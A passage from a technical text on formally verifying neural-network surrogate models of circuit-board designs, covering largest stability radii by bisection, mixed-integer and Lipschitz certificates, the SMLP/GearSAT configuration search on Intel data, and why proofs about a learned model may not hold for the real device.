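Rounding also affects counterexamples. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small tolerance, which in effect enlarged the region. If the stability region for a trace width ends at 0.32 millimetres, a failure at 0.32001 doesn't refute the assertion. With the tolerance, however, one tool could prove the assertion, another could "refute" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues required the input to satisfy the specification exactly. They still accepted counterexamples whose output was off by at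 most 0.0001, but did not use such counterexamples to mark another tool's proof as wrong.

Tools lost 150 points for a wrong answer and earned 10 for a correct one, yet eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. Rounding doesn't explain all of these errors. Agate had 955, and its developer attributes part of its poor result to a bug in the code that prepares counterexamples. The results table doesn't separate false proofs from faulty counterexamples, so these counts don't show how likely a reported PASS is to be wrong.

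The engineer can easily detect a false FAIL by evaluating the model at the counterexample. A PASS comes with nothing similar to check unless the verifier also writes out its reasoning. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) works with a version of Marabou that does this. For the two-neuron network, such a proof could be the table of four cases, with the contradictory inequalities listed for each case. A separate, much simpler program could check those inequalities with exact fractions, even if the search that found them used rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues call such proofs a long-term goal for the competition, which doesn't yet require them.

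Until then, the engineer can use a floating-point verifier to check a slightly stricter requirement than the device needs, for example an operating margin of 3.01 dB instead of 3 dB. The extra 0.01 dB covers rounding as long as the accumulated error stays below it. This is likely for a modest network with weights of ordinary size, but it is not proved. If the design passes at 3 dB and fails at 3.01 dB, it is worth running an exact solver, which takes longer.

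## Finding the largest radius a configuration can bear

A board design that passes at a required radius of 0.02 millimetres might fail at 0.021 or pass up to 0.2, and the check returns PASS either way. The difference matters if a new supplier can only guarantee a tolerance of 0.03 millimetres, or if two designs both pass and the engineer has to pick one. A FAIL doesn't show how close the design came to passing, either. If the assertion holds up to 0.019 millimetres, a slightly tighter process would be enough, but if it holds only up to 0.001, the design probably has to change.

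The largest radius R(p*) determines the result in all of these cases, because the check passes at every smaller radius and fails at every larger one. An engineer can therefore find R(p*) by running the same check at different radii.

### Bisection

Bisection starts from one radius that passes and one that fails. Ordinary verification at p* provides the passing radius, r = 0. To find a failing radius, the engineer can double a trial radius until the check fails. If the knobs have finite ranges, the doubling can stop once the radius covers every legal value. For example, if a knob runs from −2 to 2 and p* = −1, no legal value is more than 3 away from p*, so a pass at radius 3 means that R(p*) is infinite.

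The engineer then checks the midpoint. If the check passes, the midpoint becomes the new lower end of the interval; otherwise, it becomes the new upper end. Either way the interval halves, so ten checks shrink an interval of 0.1 millimetres by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, to about 0.0001 millimetres.

The two-neuron network from the last section has the output

y = 3 − max{2p + x − 1, 0} + max{p + x − 1, 0},

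with x between 0 and 1, p* = 0.5 and the assertion y ≥ 1. Its worst output over the region of radius r is 2.5 − r, so the exact largest radius is 1.5. A script without that formula could start from the interval between 0 and 2:

| Check | Radius | Worst output | Result | R(p*) lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | pass | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | pass | 1.5 and 2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.75 | fail | 1.5 and 1.75 |
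| 4 | 1.625 | 0.875 | fail | 1.5 and 1.625 |
| 10 | 1.502 | 0.998 | fail | 1.5 and 1.502 |

None of the six modes that Brauße and colleagues describe in the SMLP manual returns the largest radius, so the script has to edit the radius in the specification file and rerun verify mode at each step of the bisection. Every run must use the same learned model, because two neural networks trained from different random seeds will usually have different largest radii. The manual's sample command for verify mode trains a new model each time, so the script has to use SMLP's options to save a model once and reuse it.

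If the solver runs out of time at the midpoint, the script can try other radii on either side. It then reports the interval between the largest radius that passed and the smallest that failed. Checks tend to be slowest near R(p*), where the worst output is only just above or below the threshold and rough bounds can't show which.

Brauße and colleagues also use bisection in SMLP's optimiser, but they search over the guaranteed output and hold the stability region fixed. For a single p*, an engineer can use the same curve to find the guaranteed output at a given radius or the largest radius for a required output. In the two-neuron network, the guaranteed output at radius r is 2.5 − r, so the largest radius for the assertion y ≥ T is 2.5 − T. Requiring y ≥ 2 instead of y ≥ 1 reduces the radius from 1.5 to 0.5, and requiring y ≥ 2.5 leaves no tolerance.

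### Counterexamples as upper bounds

A failed check returns a counterexample at some distance d from p*, and R(p*) can't exceed d. This distance may be well below the radius of the check. In the manual's sample run, the two knobs had moved by 0.5 and 0.125 in the counterexample, so the largest radius there is at most 0.5, whatever radius the run used.

In the last section, the counterexample for the two-neuron network at radius 2 was p' = 2.5 with x = 0. It lies at the edge of the region, so it gives no tighter bound on R(p*) than the verdict already did. The engineer can tighten the bound without the solver by keeping x = 0, moving p' back towards 0.5 and evaluating the model a few times. The output is 0.75 at p' = 2.25 and 0.99 at p' = 2.01. Both violate the assertion, so R(p*) is at most 1.51. With more tunable parameters, this method explores only the line between p* and one counterexample,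 and a closer failure may lie in another direction or occur at another input.

If the script checks the midpoint every time and, after a failure, lowers the upper end to the counterexample's distance d, the interval at least halves at each step and often shrinks further. Repeatedly asking the solver for a counterexample closer than the last one, without checking midpoints, could be slow because the distances might fall only from 2.5 to 2.49 to 2.48.

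Bayesian optimisation can also find counterexamples. It fits a statistical model to the points evaluated so far and uses it to choose the next one. Brauße and colleagues compared it with an SMT solver on one of the Intel networks. Their running times average about 40 seconds per counterexample for the solver and 0.16 seconds for Bayesian optimisation, but the two runs examined different configurations, so this is only a rough comparison. A script could try Bayesian optimisation first at each radius and call the solver only if no counterexample is found.

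### Minimising the distance directly

Instead of repeating a yes-or-no question, the engineer can ask for the nearest violation. For the two-neuron network, the problem is to minimise t subject to

- |p' − 0.5| ≤ t and 0 ≤ x ≤ 1
- y = M(p', x)
- y ≤ 1.

A mixed-integer programme can express this for any ReLU network. Such a programme minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Each unit gets a variable z that is 1 if the unit copies its sum and 0 if it outputs zero. If the sum s always lies between a negative number l and a positive number h, the unit's output u satisfies

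u ≥ 0, u ≥ s, u ≤ h·z and u ≤ s − l(1 − z).

When z = 1, the second and fourth conditions force u = s, and when z = 0, the first and third force u = 0. People call this the big-M encoding, after the large constants usually used in place of h and −l.

In the two-neuron network, the values of z correspond to the four cases in the solver's proof. The condition y ≤ 1 can hold only when both units copy their sums and p' ≥ 2. The minimum distance is therefore 1.5, which the programme finds in one run.

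The programme uses y ≤ 1, although the assertion fails only for y < 1, because optimisation solvers don't accept strict inequalities. This can only make the computed radius too small, which is safe. If the output reached 1 somewhere without going below it, the programme would count that point as a failure and return a distance smaller than R(p*).

One run can take much longer than ten checks. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) compares two problems on image classifiers. The first is to find the worst image within a fixed limit on the perturbation, and the second is to find the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The second was considerably harder, and only the smaller networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, were manageable for every encoding tested. The paper attributes this to the lack of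 bounds on the perturbed image in the second problem. Without them, l and h are large, and the constraints restrict a unit only loosely until the solver has fixed its z.

Once the engineer has a counterexample at distance 1.6, the nearest violation can't be further away, so the programme can restrict p' to between −1.1 and 2.1 and calculate tighter values of l and h from that range.

### Safe radii from cheap bounds

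A method that can prove the assertion but can't refute it still gives a lower bound on R(p*). In the literature on neural networks, a radius that has been proved safe is called a certified radius. For the two-neuron network, interval arithmetic gave y ≥ 2 − 2r. The bound is at least 1 when r ≤ 0.5, so interval arithmetic certifies a radius of 0.5, a third of the true radius.

Another cheap certificate uses a limit on how fast the output can change, known as a Lipschitz bound. Suppose moving the knob by d never changes y by more than L·d, for any permitted input. Let m be the margin at p*, meaning the amount by which the worst output there exceeds the threshold. A drift of r can use up at most L·r of that margin, so

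R(p*) ≥ m/L.

At p* = 0.5 the worst output is 2.5 and the threshold is 1, so m = 1.5. The four cases of the network have slopes in p of −1, −2, 1 and 0, so the output never changes faster than 2 per unit of p, and L = 2. The certified radius is therefore m/L = 1.5/2 = 0.75.

Finding the steepest slope by listing the cases is impractical for a large network. A cruder upper bound on the slope comes from multiplying the absolute weights along each path from the knob to the output and adding the products. Here that gives 2 + 1 = 3, and the certified radius falls to 0.5. The certificate also assumes that the permitted inputs don't depend on the knobs. If drift allows an input that was forbidden at p*, the margin m doesn't cover that input.

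| Method | Certified radius | True radius divided by certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.5 | 3 |
| Lipschitz bound, slope 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Lipschitz bound, slope 2 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Triangle bound | 1.09 | 1.4 |
| Exact solver | 1.5 | 1 |

All these radii are safe, because each method underestimates the worst output. They are low because each method combines circumstances that can't occur together. The Lipschitz bound combines the smallest margin with the steepest slope. But at the inputs with the smallest margin, x ≥ 0.5, the output falls by only 1 for each unit the knob rises. At the other inputs, the output may fall by 2 per unit at first, but those inputs start with more margin, and the steep part ends before p' reaches 1.

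Bisection with interval arithmetic alone converges to 0.5. This is only a lower bound on the largest radius, because failing to find a proof at r = 0.6 doesn't show that the assertion is false there. An engineer who mistook 0.5 for the largest radius might pay for a manufacturing process three times as precise as the design needs.

### The nearest adversarial example

For an image classifier, the corresponding number is the distance from an image to the nearest one that the network labels wrongly. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) calls this distance the minimum adversarial distortion. Every image has its own radius, so a classifier needs an average, and the paper treats a higher average over test images as a sign of better robustness. The paper's mixed-integer verifier worked on networks with hundreds of thousands of units.

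An attack on a classifier gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, just as a counterexample gives only an upper bound on a design's stability radius. This once made it hard to tell whether a defence worked. If known attacks start to fail, the nearest adversarial example may be farther away, or the attacks may just be missing it. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) used formal verification to find examples that are provably the nearest. On small networks, it found that adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, did increase the distance.

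*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) estimated how far certified radii fall short of the true radius. For ten images from each of two data sets, it found a lower limit on the true radius by bisection with linear bounds from the triangle relaxation, and an upper limit with a gradient-based attack. On MNIST, the attack's distances were 1.5 to 5 times the certified radii for networks with ordinary or adversarial training. The true radius lies between the two limits, so these ratios may overstate how weak the certificates are.

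The ratio fell below 1.5 for networks trained with such bounds. This kind of training suits a classifier better than a design model. A company can replace its classifier with one that is easier to certify, because the classifier is the product. But a learned model of a circuit board has to predict what the board does, and training it to be easier to certify may make its predictions worse.

The results of the 2026 competition suggest that splitting has since closed much of this gap at a fixed radius. The competition poses yes-or-no questions, so an engineer who wants the largest radius from a competing tool still has to repeat the check at different radii. The organisers set a limit of about two minutes per check for the aircraft networks, so ten checks would take at most about 20 minutes.

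### Several knobs

When a design has several knobs, the engineer can set the radius of each knob i to t·τᵢ, where τᵢ is its tolerance, and search for the largest t at which the assertion still holds. This t is a safety factor. A value of 1 means the assertion holds throughout the tolerances with no margin, and a value of 2.5 means it would still hold if every tolerance were two and a half times as wide.

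In the manual's counterexample, the first knob deviates by 0.5 and the second by 0.125. If their tolerances were 0.7 and 0.2, these deviations would be 71% and 63% of tolerance, so t would be at most 0.71 and the design couldn't meet its tolerances. The first deviation is four times the second in raw units, but the two are nearly equal as fractions of tolerance.

If the engineer instead wants to know the largest radius for each knob separately, the question may have no single answer. Take two knobs with p* = (0, 0) and the assertion p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1. Over a box with radii r₁ and r₂, the sum can be as high as r₁ + r₂. The check therefore passes exactly when

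r₁ + r₂ ≤ 1.

Every box with r₁ + r₂ = 1 is maximal, because neither radius can grow unless the other shrinks. The radii (0.5, 0.5), (0.9, 0.1) and (1, 0) are all maximal, and the model gives no reason to prefer one of them.

If a script enlarges one radius at a time, the box it returns depends on the order of the knobs. Starting with p₁ gives (1, 0), which leaves p₂ with no tolerance. Testing each knob alone while holding the other fixed is worse, because it allows each to drift by 1, and a device with both at 1 has a sum of 2, which is over the limit of 1. With 44 knobs and the same kind of limit on their sum, each knob alone could drift by 1, but the radius for all of them together would be 1/44, or about 0.023.

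The engineer has to choose among the maximal boxes by a criterion from outside the model, and cost is often a sensible one. Suppose holding a knob to radius r costs c/r, where c is 4 for the first knob and 1 for the second. The cheapest maximal box has radii of 2/3 and 1/3 and costs 6 + 3 = 9, whereas equal radii cost 8 + 2 = 10. If no costs are available, the engineer can choose the box with the greatest volume, here (0.5, 0.5). That choice doesn't depend on the units, since changing a knob's unit multiplies every volume by the same factor.

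### Listing the safe regions

Verifying a box around p* doesn't establish whether the assertion holds elsewhere in the design space. In the two-neuron network, the assertion holds for every p' up to 2 and fails above it. The parameter can therefore decrease from p* by any amount but increase by only 1.5, and a symmetric radius of 1.5 doesn't show that decreases are harmless. A designer who knew this could lower p* to tolerate more drift.

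In their 2024 conference paper *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues try to find all the regions where a property holds. They point out that a verifier may call two networks unsafe even though one fails only in a small area around the counterexample and the other fails in many places. Listing every safe region exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, so they approximate them.

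The ε-ProVe method draws random points from a box and evaluates the network at each. It records the box as safe if every point satisfies the property and as unsafe if every point violates it. Otherwise, it halves the box and repeats the test on both halves, down to a minimum side length ε.

The guarantee uses the same rule for failure-free samples that was applied earlier to manufacturing noise. If more than 0.5% of a box violated the property, n random points would all miss the violations with probability below 0.995ⁿ. A single box needs 1,379 points to bring this probability down to 0.1%. A run may return thousands of boxes, and the guarantee has to hold for all of them, so Marzari and colleagues draw 3,500 points per box, which is enough for up to 10,000 boxes. With 99.9% confidence, at least 99.5% of every box is then safe.

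On a small network with two inputs, the method found 251 safe boxes in 0.3 seconds, covering 43.69% of the space. Exact enumeration took 196 minutes and gave 44.46%. On one of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, the method found 2,462 boxes in 26.9 seconds, covering 97.47% of the space. A million random samples gave an estimate of 99.25%, but sampling can't show where the safe areas are. In two other tests, the method classified the whole space as safe, and a formal verifier confirmed both results.

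There is also a guarantee on how much of the safe space the list covers, but it weakens quickly as knobs are added. If the safe space divides into boxes whose sides are at least k times ε, the list covers at least a fraction

((k − 2)/k)ᵈ

of it, where d is the number of dimensions. For k = 10 this is 64% in two dimensions and about 0.005% in 44.

A "safe" box may still contain violations in up to 0.5% of its volume, which would be enough for an attacker. The boxes also cover knobs and inputs together, but a configuration is acceptable only if the assertion holds for every permitted input. The list is therefore best used to choose a promising p*, ideally in the middle of a large region that spans all the inputs, where the engineer can then run the stability check.

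### The stability radius in control theory

The term "stability radius" comes from an older problem about systems that change over time. Hinrichsen and Pritchard introduced real and complex stability radii in *Stability radii of linear systems* (1986) for systems of the form ẋ = Ax, where x is now a list of quantities describing the system's state, ẋ is their rate of change and A is a constant matrix. The system is stable if the state always decays to zero, which happens exactly when every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part.

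Genin, Ştefan and Van Dooren (2002), in *Real and complex stability radii of polynomial matrices*, define the radius as the size of the smallest matrix Δ for which A + Δ is no longer stable. If Δ may contain complex numbers, the radius has the formula

r(A) = 1 / sup ‖(iωI − A)⁻¹‖,

where the supremum runs over all real ω, I is the identity matrix and i is the square root of −1. The formula searches the imaginary axis because an eigenvalue has to cross it on the way to instability. When the Euclidean norm measures the size of Δ, as *2D Eigenvalue Problem I* (2019) sets out, the radius is also the minimum over ω of the smallest singular value of A − iωI, a number that measures how close a matrix is to having no inverse.

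For the single equation ẋ = −2x, the matrix A is the number −2 and the norm is an absolute value. The formula becomes the minimum over ω of |iω + 2| = √(4 + ω²), which is 2 at ω = 0. Adding 2 to the coefficient gives ẋ = 0, and the state no longer decays.

*Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited* (Noferini and Poloni, 2026), a survey of such distances, cites a 1988 method by Byers that finds this one by bisection. For each trial size σ, the method tests whether a matrix built from A and σ has an eigenvalue on the imaginary axis. For ẋ = −2x, that matrix has rows (−2, −σ) and (σ, 2), and its eigenvalues, ±√(4 − σ²), reach the imaginary axis at σ = 2, which is again the radius.

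With two equations, a system can look far more robust than it is. Consider

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + 100x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₂.

Both eigenvalues are −1, a distance of 1 from zero, but adding the small term 0.01x₁ to the second equation moves one of them to zero, and the radius is only about 0.01. The eigenvalues alone don't show this sensitivity, just as the margin at p* doesn't show how quickly drift can reduce it.

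Suppose the device has no path by which x₁ could influence x₂, so the missing coefficient stays exactly zero. Only the other three coefficients can drift, and one of them has to change by at least 1 to make the system unstable. The radius is then 1, a hundred times larger than before. Noferini and Poloni note that using distance as a measure of robustness is somewhat controversial, and they point to restricted perturbations of this kind. Restrictions also make the mathematics harder. Genin and colleagues give a more complicated formula for when Δ must be real, and according to the survey, it is NP-hard even to decide whether a set of real matrices defined by linear equations contains one without an inverse.

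The stability check handles such restrictions automatically, since only the knobs vary and the learned model determines the effect of their drift. Control theory covers behaviour over time, which the learned model M(p, x) = y leaves out. So a board can pass the check at a large radius and still contain a feedback loop that oscillates, unless one of the outputs measures the oscillation.

### Failures beyond the radius

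A radius describes the region around one point. Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap decision theory applies the same idea to decisions under severe uncertainty, where the available estimate may be very poor. For each decision, the analyst finds how far the truth could be from the estimate before the outcome becomes unacceptable, and prefers the decision that tolerates the largest error.

Moshe Sniedovich objected in 2010 that the stability radius is a local measure and therefore unsuited to severe uncertainty. Suppose design A fails only in a tiny area at distance 1 from the estimate, while design B works up to distance 1.2 and fails everywhere beyond it. B has the larger radius, but if the estimate could be wrong by up to 50, A works almost everywhere in that range and B almost nowhere.

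Defenders of info-gap reply that the theory isn't confined to small deviations, since it puts no upper limit on the error it considers. They add that the analyst judges whether the tolerance is enough from the whole curve of tolerable error against required performance, like the 2.5 − T of the two-neuron network, rather than from a single radius. This answers part of the objection, since a large radius does cover large errors. But it doesn't help with A and B, because the calculation stops at the nearest failure for each required performance, and what happens beyond that failure doesn't affect the curve.

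The objection is weak for manufacturing tolerances. The designer chooses the centre of the region, p*, rather than estimating it, and the factory can measure how far its boards deviate from it. If they stay within 0.02 millimetres, A and B (with distances in millimetres) are equally good. B's failures farther from p* don't matter because the factory won't make such boards.

The objection becomes serious when the centre is a guess. An engineer may take the permittivity of a new board material to be 3.5, from a supplier's preliminary data, and later find that it is 3.9. A radius of 0.1 around 3.5 covers the variation between boards but not that mistake. The engineer can widen the region until it covers the uncertainty in the centre as well, or measure the material first.

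Ranking designs by their largest radius can mislead. Once a design's radius covers every drift that can occur, a larger radius adds nothing, and a design with a smaller but sufficient radius may perform better. A design can also rank first because of the limits of the specification. In the manual's piecewise example, with x between −1 and 0, the configuration with the largest finite radius is p* = −2, where R(p*) = 2. But −2 is the lowest legal value of the knob, so half of the region within that radius lies outside the legal range, and the check did not cover it.

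## Use on hardware designs, and whether a result on the model holds for the device

Engineers usually configure devices like those in the Intel data by hand. In their 2020 paper, Brauße and colleagues propose searching for a configuration that passes the stability check. Checking a fixed configuration is one step of that search.

### Searching for a stable configuration

The search algorithm, GearSAT, repeats four steps:

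1. Find a candidate p that the designer may choose and that satisfies the assertion for at least one permitted input.
2. Search the stability region of p for a counterexample.
3. If there is none, return p as a stable configuration.
4. Otherwise, take the counterexample's knob values p', exclude every configuration whose region contains p', and go back to step 1.

If step 1 finds no candidate, no stable configuration exists. The exclusions can't remove a stable configuration, because the assertion fails at p' and a stable configuration has no point in its region where the assertion fails. Step 1 can't miss one either, because a stable configuration lies in its own region and so satisfies the assertion for every permitted input.

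The two-neuron network from the earlier sections shows the search at work. Its worst output at a positive knob value p' is 3 − p', so the assertion y ≥ 1 holds up to p' = 2. Suppose the required radius is 1 and the designer may choose any p from 0 to 4. The stable configurations are then those from 0 to 1, and a search might run as follows:

| Candidate | Its region | Counterexample | Configurations excluded |
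|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 to 3 | 3 | 2 to 4 |
| 1.8 | 0.8 to 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.5 to 3.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 to 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.1 to 3.1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 to 1.9 | none | |

After each failed candidate, GearSAT excludes an interval of configurations, or a box if there are several knobs. Excluding only the candidate itself would remove one point out of infinitely many on a continuous range, and the search might never end. The shape of the excluded set depends on the shape of the region around each configuration. With a relative radius of 10%, a counterexample at 9 excludes the configurations from about 8.2 to 10, because their regions contain 9.

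Steps 1 and 2 are each a single query without "for all", a kind of query that SMT solvers handle well. When Brauße and colleagues gave the whole statement, "there exists a p such that for all p' …", directly to the solvers Z3 and CVC4, neither solved any of their problems.

The same search can look for the best guaranteed output. The program raises the threshold after each success, or bisects on it, until it finds no stable configuration. It can also list several stable regions. After finding one configuration, it requires the next to be more than 2r away, so that the two boxes don't overlap.

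### What δ does

GearSAT can still run forever. If the designer may choose only values from 1 to 4 in the example above, p = 1 is the only stable configuration. The solver might propose 1.5, then 1.25, then 1.125, and find a counterexample at the upper end of the region each time. Each time, it excludes more values above 1 but leaves some untried, so it may never try 1 itself.

The version that Brauße and colleagues call GearSATδ also excludes every configuration within δ of one whose region contains the counterexample, where δ is a positive constant that the user chooses. For a fixed radius r, this excludes everything within r + δ of the counterexample. The candidate that just failed has a region that contains the counterexample, so every later candidate must be more than δ away from that failed candidate. A bounded design space has room for only finitely many points that far apart, so the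 search must stop.

This guarantees little about running time. If k knobs each range from 0 to 1, there could be up to (1/δ)ᵏ candidates, which is ten billion for five knobs and δ = 0.01.

The larger exclusions can also remove a stable configuration. With δ = 0.1, the candidate 1.05 has a counterexample at 2.05, which excludes everything from 0.95 to 3.15, including p = 1, which is stable at radius 1. No candidates remain, so the search returns "δ-unsatisfiable". This result is correct only in the sense that no permitted configuration is stable at radius 1.1.

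The search is δ-complete, meaning that it ends with either a configuration that is stable at r or a proof that none is stable at r + δ. If some configurations are stable at r but none is stable at r + δ, the search may give either answer, and both count as correct. δ doesn't weaken a positive answer, because any configuration the search returns has passed the full check at r. δ measures only distance between knob settings, so δ-completeness doesn't guarantee that the learned model closely matches the device.

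### Adding Bayesian optimisation

Most of the running time goes into finding candidates and counterexamples, and neither task needs a proof, so in 2022 Brauße and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation for both. If it proposes a p' at which the learned model's output is below the threshold, evaluating the model confirms the failure without a solver. If it finds no such p', one may still exist, and the SMT solver has to find a counterexample or prove that there is none. The search for candidates is divided in the same way. To steer Bayesian optimisation away from excluded configurations, the program replaces the true output there with the low output of a known counterexample. The solver still proves every region that the program returns, so the combined method keeps GearSATδ's guarantees.

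### Experiments on Intel data

The 2020 experiments used the ten data sets from Intel's Electrical Validation Lab, in which the output measures signal quality on a scale from 0 to 1. The data sets have five to eight features besides the channel and the byte, which identify a connection. Brauße and colleagues trained networks with hidden layers of 14 and 7 units, far fewer than the 300 units in each ACAS Xu aircraft network.

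The stability radius was 10% of the chosen value for numerical features and 5 clock ticks for the integer feature. The paper explains that the sampling error of analog equipment can depend on the intended value. But if the 10% applied to the rescaled features, any feature whose chosen value was near 0 had almost no tolerance.

For each of the 16 combinations of channel and byte, the program looked for up to 100 separate stable regions at the highest threshold it could reach, in steps of 0.05. The paper gives detailed results for two receiver data sets and two transmitter data sets, which it describes as representative.

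| Data set | Combinations at 0.9 | At 0.85 | At 0.8 | Search time per combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s2, receiver | 5 | 7 | 4 | 4 to 57 minutes |
| s2, transmitter | 14 | 2 | 0 | 42 seconds to 6 minutes |
| h1, receiver | 10 | 5 | 1 | 28 minutes to 7.3 hours |
| h1, transmitter | 15 | 1 | 0 | 6 to 96 minutes |

The value 0.9 may not be the best possible, because the program didn't try 0.95 for the combinations that reached 0.9. Most searches found all 100 regions, but one receiver combination had a single region at its best threshold.

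Engineers often want one configuration to serve several bytes, but a region that is safe for one byte may not be safe for another. On one receiver channel, 87 of the 100 regions found for byte 5 were also safe for byte 6, while only 5 of the 100 regions found for byte 6 were safe for byte 5.

The 2022 experiments used six networks from the same lab, again with radii proportional to the chosen values. The program searched for the highest guaranteed output to within 0.05, with and without Bayesian optimisation for each of the two tasks. Runs stopped after two days.

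| Network | Solver alone | Bayesian search for counterexamples only | For candidates only | For both | Time with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 | over 2 days |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.3 hours |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | over 2 days |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 9 minutes |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 | over 2 days |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 18 minutes |

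The gain came mainly from better candidates. All 12 runs in which the solver chose the candidates hit the time limit, and on two networks, using Bayesian optimisation only to find counterexamples gave a worse bound than using the solver alone. Brauße and colleagues write that the combination found the best bound, 1, in every case, but their table gives 0.95 for networks 0 and 4.

For an engineer who already has a p*, the most useful figure is the time the solver needed to prove a single region free of counterexamples. The average for each run was between about 3 and 44 seconds. The long total times come from the number of candidates, which reached thousands in some runs.

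A plot in the 2022 paper shows the change in output against the distance the configuration moves, for candidates that Bayesian optimisation found on network 3. Brauße and colleagues conclude from it that early candidates are not always stable, since points close to a candidate can have outputs that differ by much more than 0.05. The plot can't be converted into a stability radius because it uses Euclidean distance, while the check uses the largest difference in any one feature. The plotted distances also extend past 60, which would be impossible if every feature ran from 0 to 1, so a feature in larger units, perhaps clock ticks, probably dominates them.

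The tool's developers ran these experiments, which test the search on small networks. One of the three developers works at Intel, and an Intel grant supported the 2022 paper. The developers argue that small models are typical of the field, where 5 to 20 input features are usually enough. On PyPI, they also list the optimisation of package and board layouts at Intel as a success story but give no measurements. All published evaluations of SMLP on hardware appear to come from the same group.

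### Measuring the proven regions

In the 2020 study, Brauße and colleagues also tested some of the proven regions on the real system. They generated 100 random samples in each stable region found for the two h1 data sets and had the lab measure the output. Of the 1,600 receiver regions, 790 (49%) remained safe, as did 1,106 of the 1,463 transmitter regions (76%).

About half of the receiver regions failed, although the solver had proved all the regions safe on the learned model, with a 10% radius on most features. The program had already discarded any region that contained a violating sample from the training data.

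Some of the 790 regions that passed may still contain failures, because if 1% of a region violates the assertion, 100 random samples will all miss the violations 37% of the time. But a region fails the test if even one measurement falls slightly short. The paper doesn't report the size of the shortfalls, so the counts show how often the model was wrong about the assertion, but not how badly the devices performed.

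### The margin that model error requires

A proof about the model M would carry over to the device f if the engineer knew how far apart the two can be. Suppose that

|f(p', x) − M(p', x)| ≤ e

for every permitted p' in the stability region and every permitted input x. If M(p', x) ≥ T + e throughout the region, then f(p', x) ≥ T throughout it. The engineer can therefore run the ordinary stability check with the threshold raised by e.

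The two-neuron network's worst output at radius r is 2.5 − r. With e = 0.3, the model must satisfy y ≥ 1.3 instead of y ≥ 1, so the largest radius falls from 1.5 to 1.2.

The same bound shows when the device must fail. Wherever the model's output is below 0.7, the device's output is below 1. The model's output reaches 0.7 at a radius of 1.8, so the device's largest radius is between 1.2 and 1.8, provided the error bound holds up to that radius. Narrowing that interval requires a smaller e rather than more verification of M.

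For assertions that aren't simple thresholds, the engineer can put the error into the query itself. Instead of requiring y = M(p', x), the query allows any y with

M(p', x) − e ≤ y ≤ M(p', x) + e,

and the solver looks for a violation among all of them. This matters for an assertion like (y₂³ + p₂)/2 > 6, which magnifies errors. If the model predicts y₂ = 2 and the true value is 1.9, the left side drops by 0.57, nearly six times the error in y₂.

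### Why test error does not supply e

Engineers normally judge a learned model by its average error on samples held out from training. The average can be low even when some errors are large. If the average absolute error is 0.05, the error could still exceed 0.3 on nearly one sample in six.

The average also covers the whole design space, while e is a bound for one region. If there are five features and the region spans a fifth of each one's range, it takes up 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, of the space, so about three of 10,000 evenly spread test samples would fall inside it.

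Searching for a good configuration makes this worse. The search selects configurations with high predicted outputs, and a prediction can be high because the device performs well there or because the model overestimates its output. Overestimates are therefore likely to be more common among the configurations a search returns than in a random test set. This may partly explain why so many proven regions failed in the lab.

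Using the largest observed error instead of the average still doesn't bound the error between samples. Samples can contradict an error bound, but they can't verify it at points that weren't sampled. *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (2026), which studies robots whose controllers engineers develop in simulation, proves that if nothing restricts the error between samples, a method that is never wrong must either decline to answer or return an arbitrarily wide range of possible behaviour.

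The paper's way out is to assume a limit on how fast the model error can change from one point to another, and to justify that limit separately from the samples, for example from known physics. Suppose the error f − M never changes by more than L·d over a distance d, and every point of the region lies within a distance h of some sample. Then

e ≤ (largest error at the samples) + L·h.

With errors of at most 0.1 at the samples, L = 2 and h = 0.1, this gives e ≤ 0.3, the figure used above. For the two-neuron network at radius 1.2, the knob ranges over an interval of length 2.4 and the input over one of length 1, so a 12-by-5 grid of 60 samples is enough. Eight features with ten grid points each would require 100 million samples, far more than a lab could measure.

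The samples can still show that an assumed L is too small. If the error is 0.1 at one sample and −0.2 at another 0.1 away, it has changed at an average rate of 3 between them, so L = 2 is too small. Passing this test doesn't confirm L, because the error could change faster where nobody measured. Noise in the measurements of the device's output complicates both calculations.

### Why a larger radius does not cover model error

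The check varies the knob settings within the stability radius, but it evaluates the same model at every setting. A badly trained model could predict y = 3 for every board, and it would then pass the assertion y ≥ 1 at every radius, regardless of the boards' actual values of y.

A less extreme model might have the right shape but be too high by 0.5 everywhere. For the two-neuron network, the model then passes at radius 1.5 while the device fails beyond a radius of 1. The engineer could require a larger radius to get a configuration with more room, which might happen to be enough. But converting the output error of 0.5 into a distance between knob settings requires knowing how steeply the output changes.

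Brauße and colleagues present stability as one way to reduce the gap between model and system, and it can help. A network can have a narrow peak where it wrongly predicts a good output. If the peak is narrower than the stability region, the check will find a bad output beside it and reject the configuration. A radius also helps if the model has the right shape but is shifted along a knob by a known amount, because the engineer can add that amount to the radius.

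There is no such protection against the opposite error, which is more dangerous for a safety requirement. If the device has a narrow range of bad settings that the model does not capture, the solver finds nothing wrong there at any radius.

### Error bounds for learned surrogates

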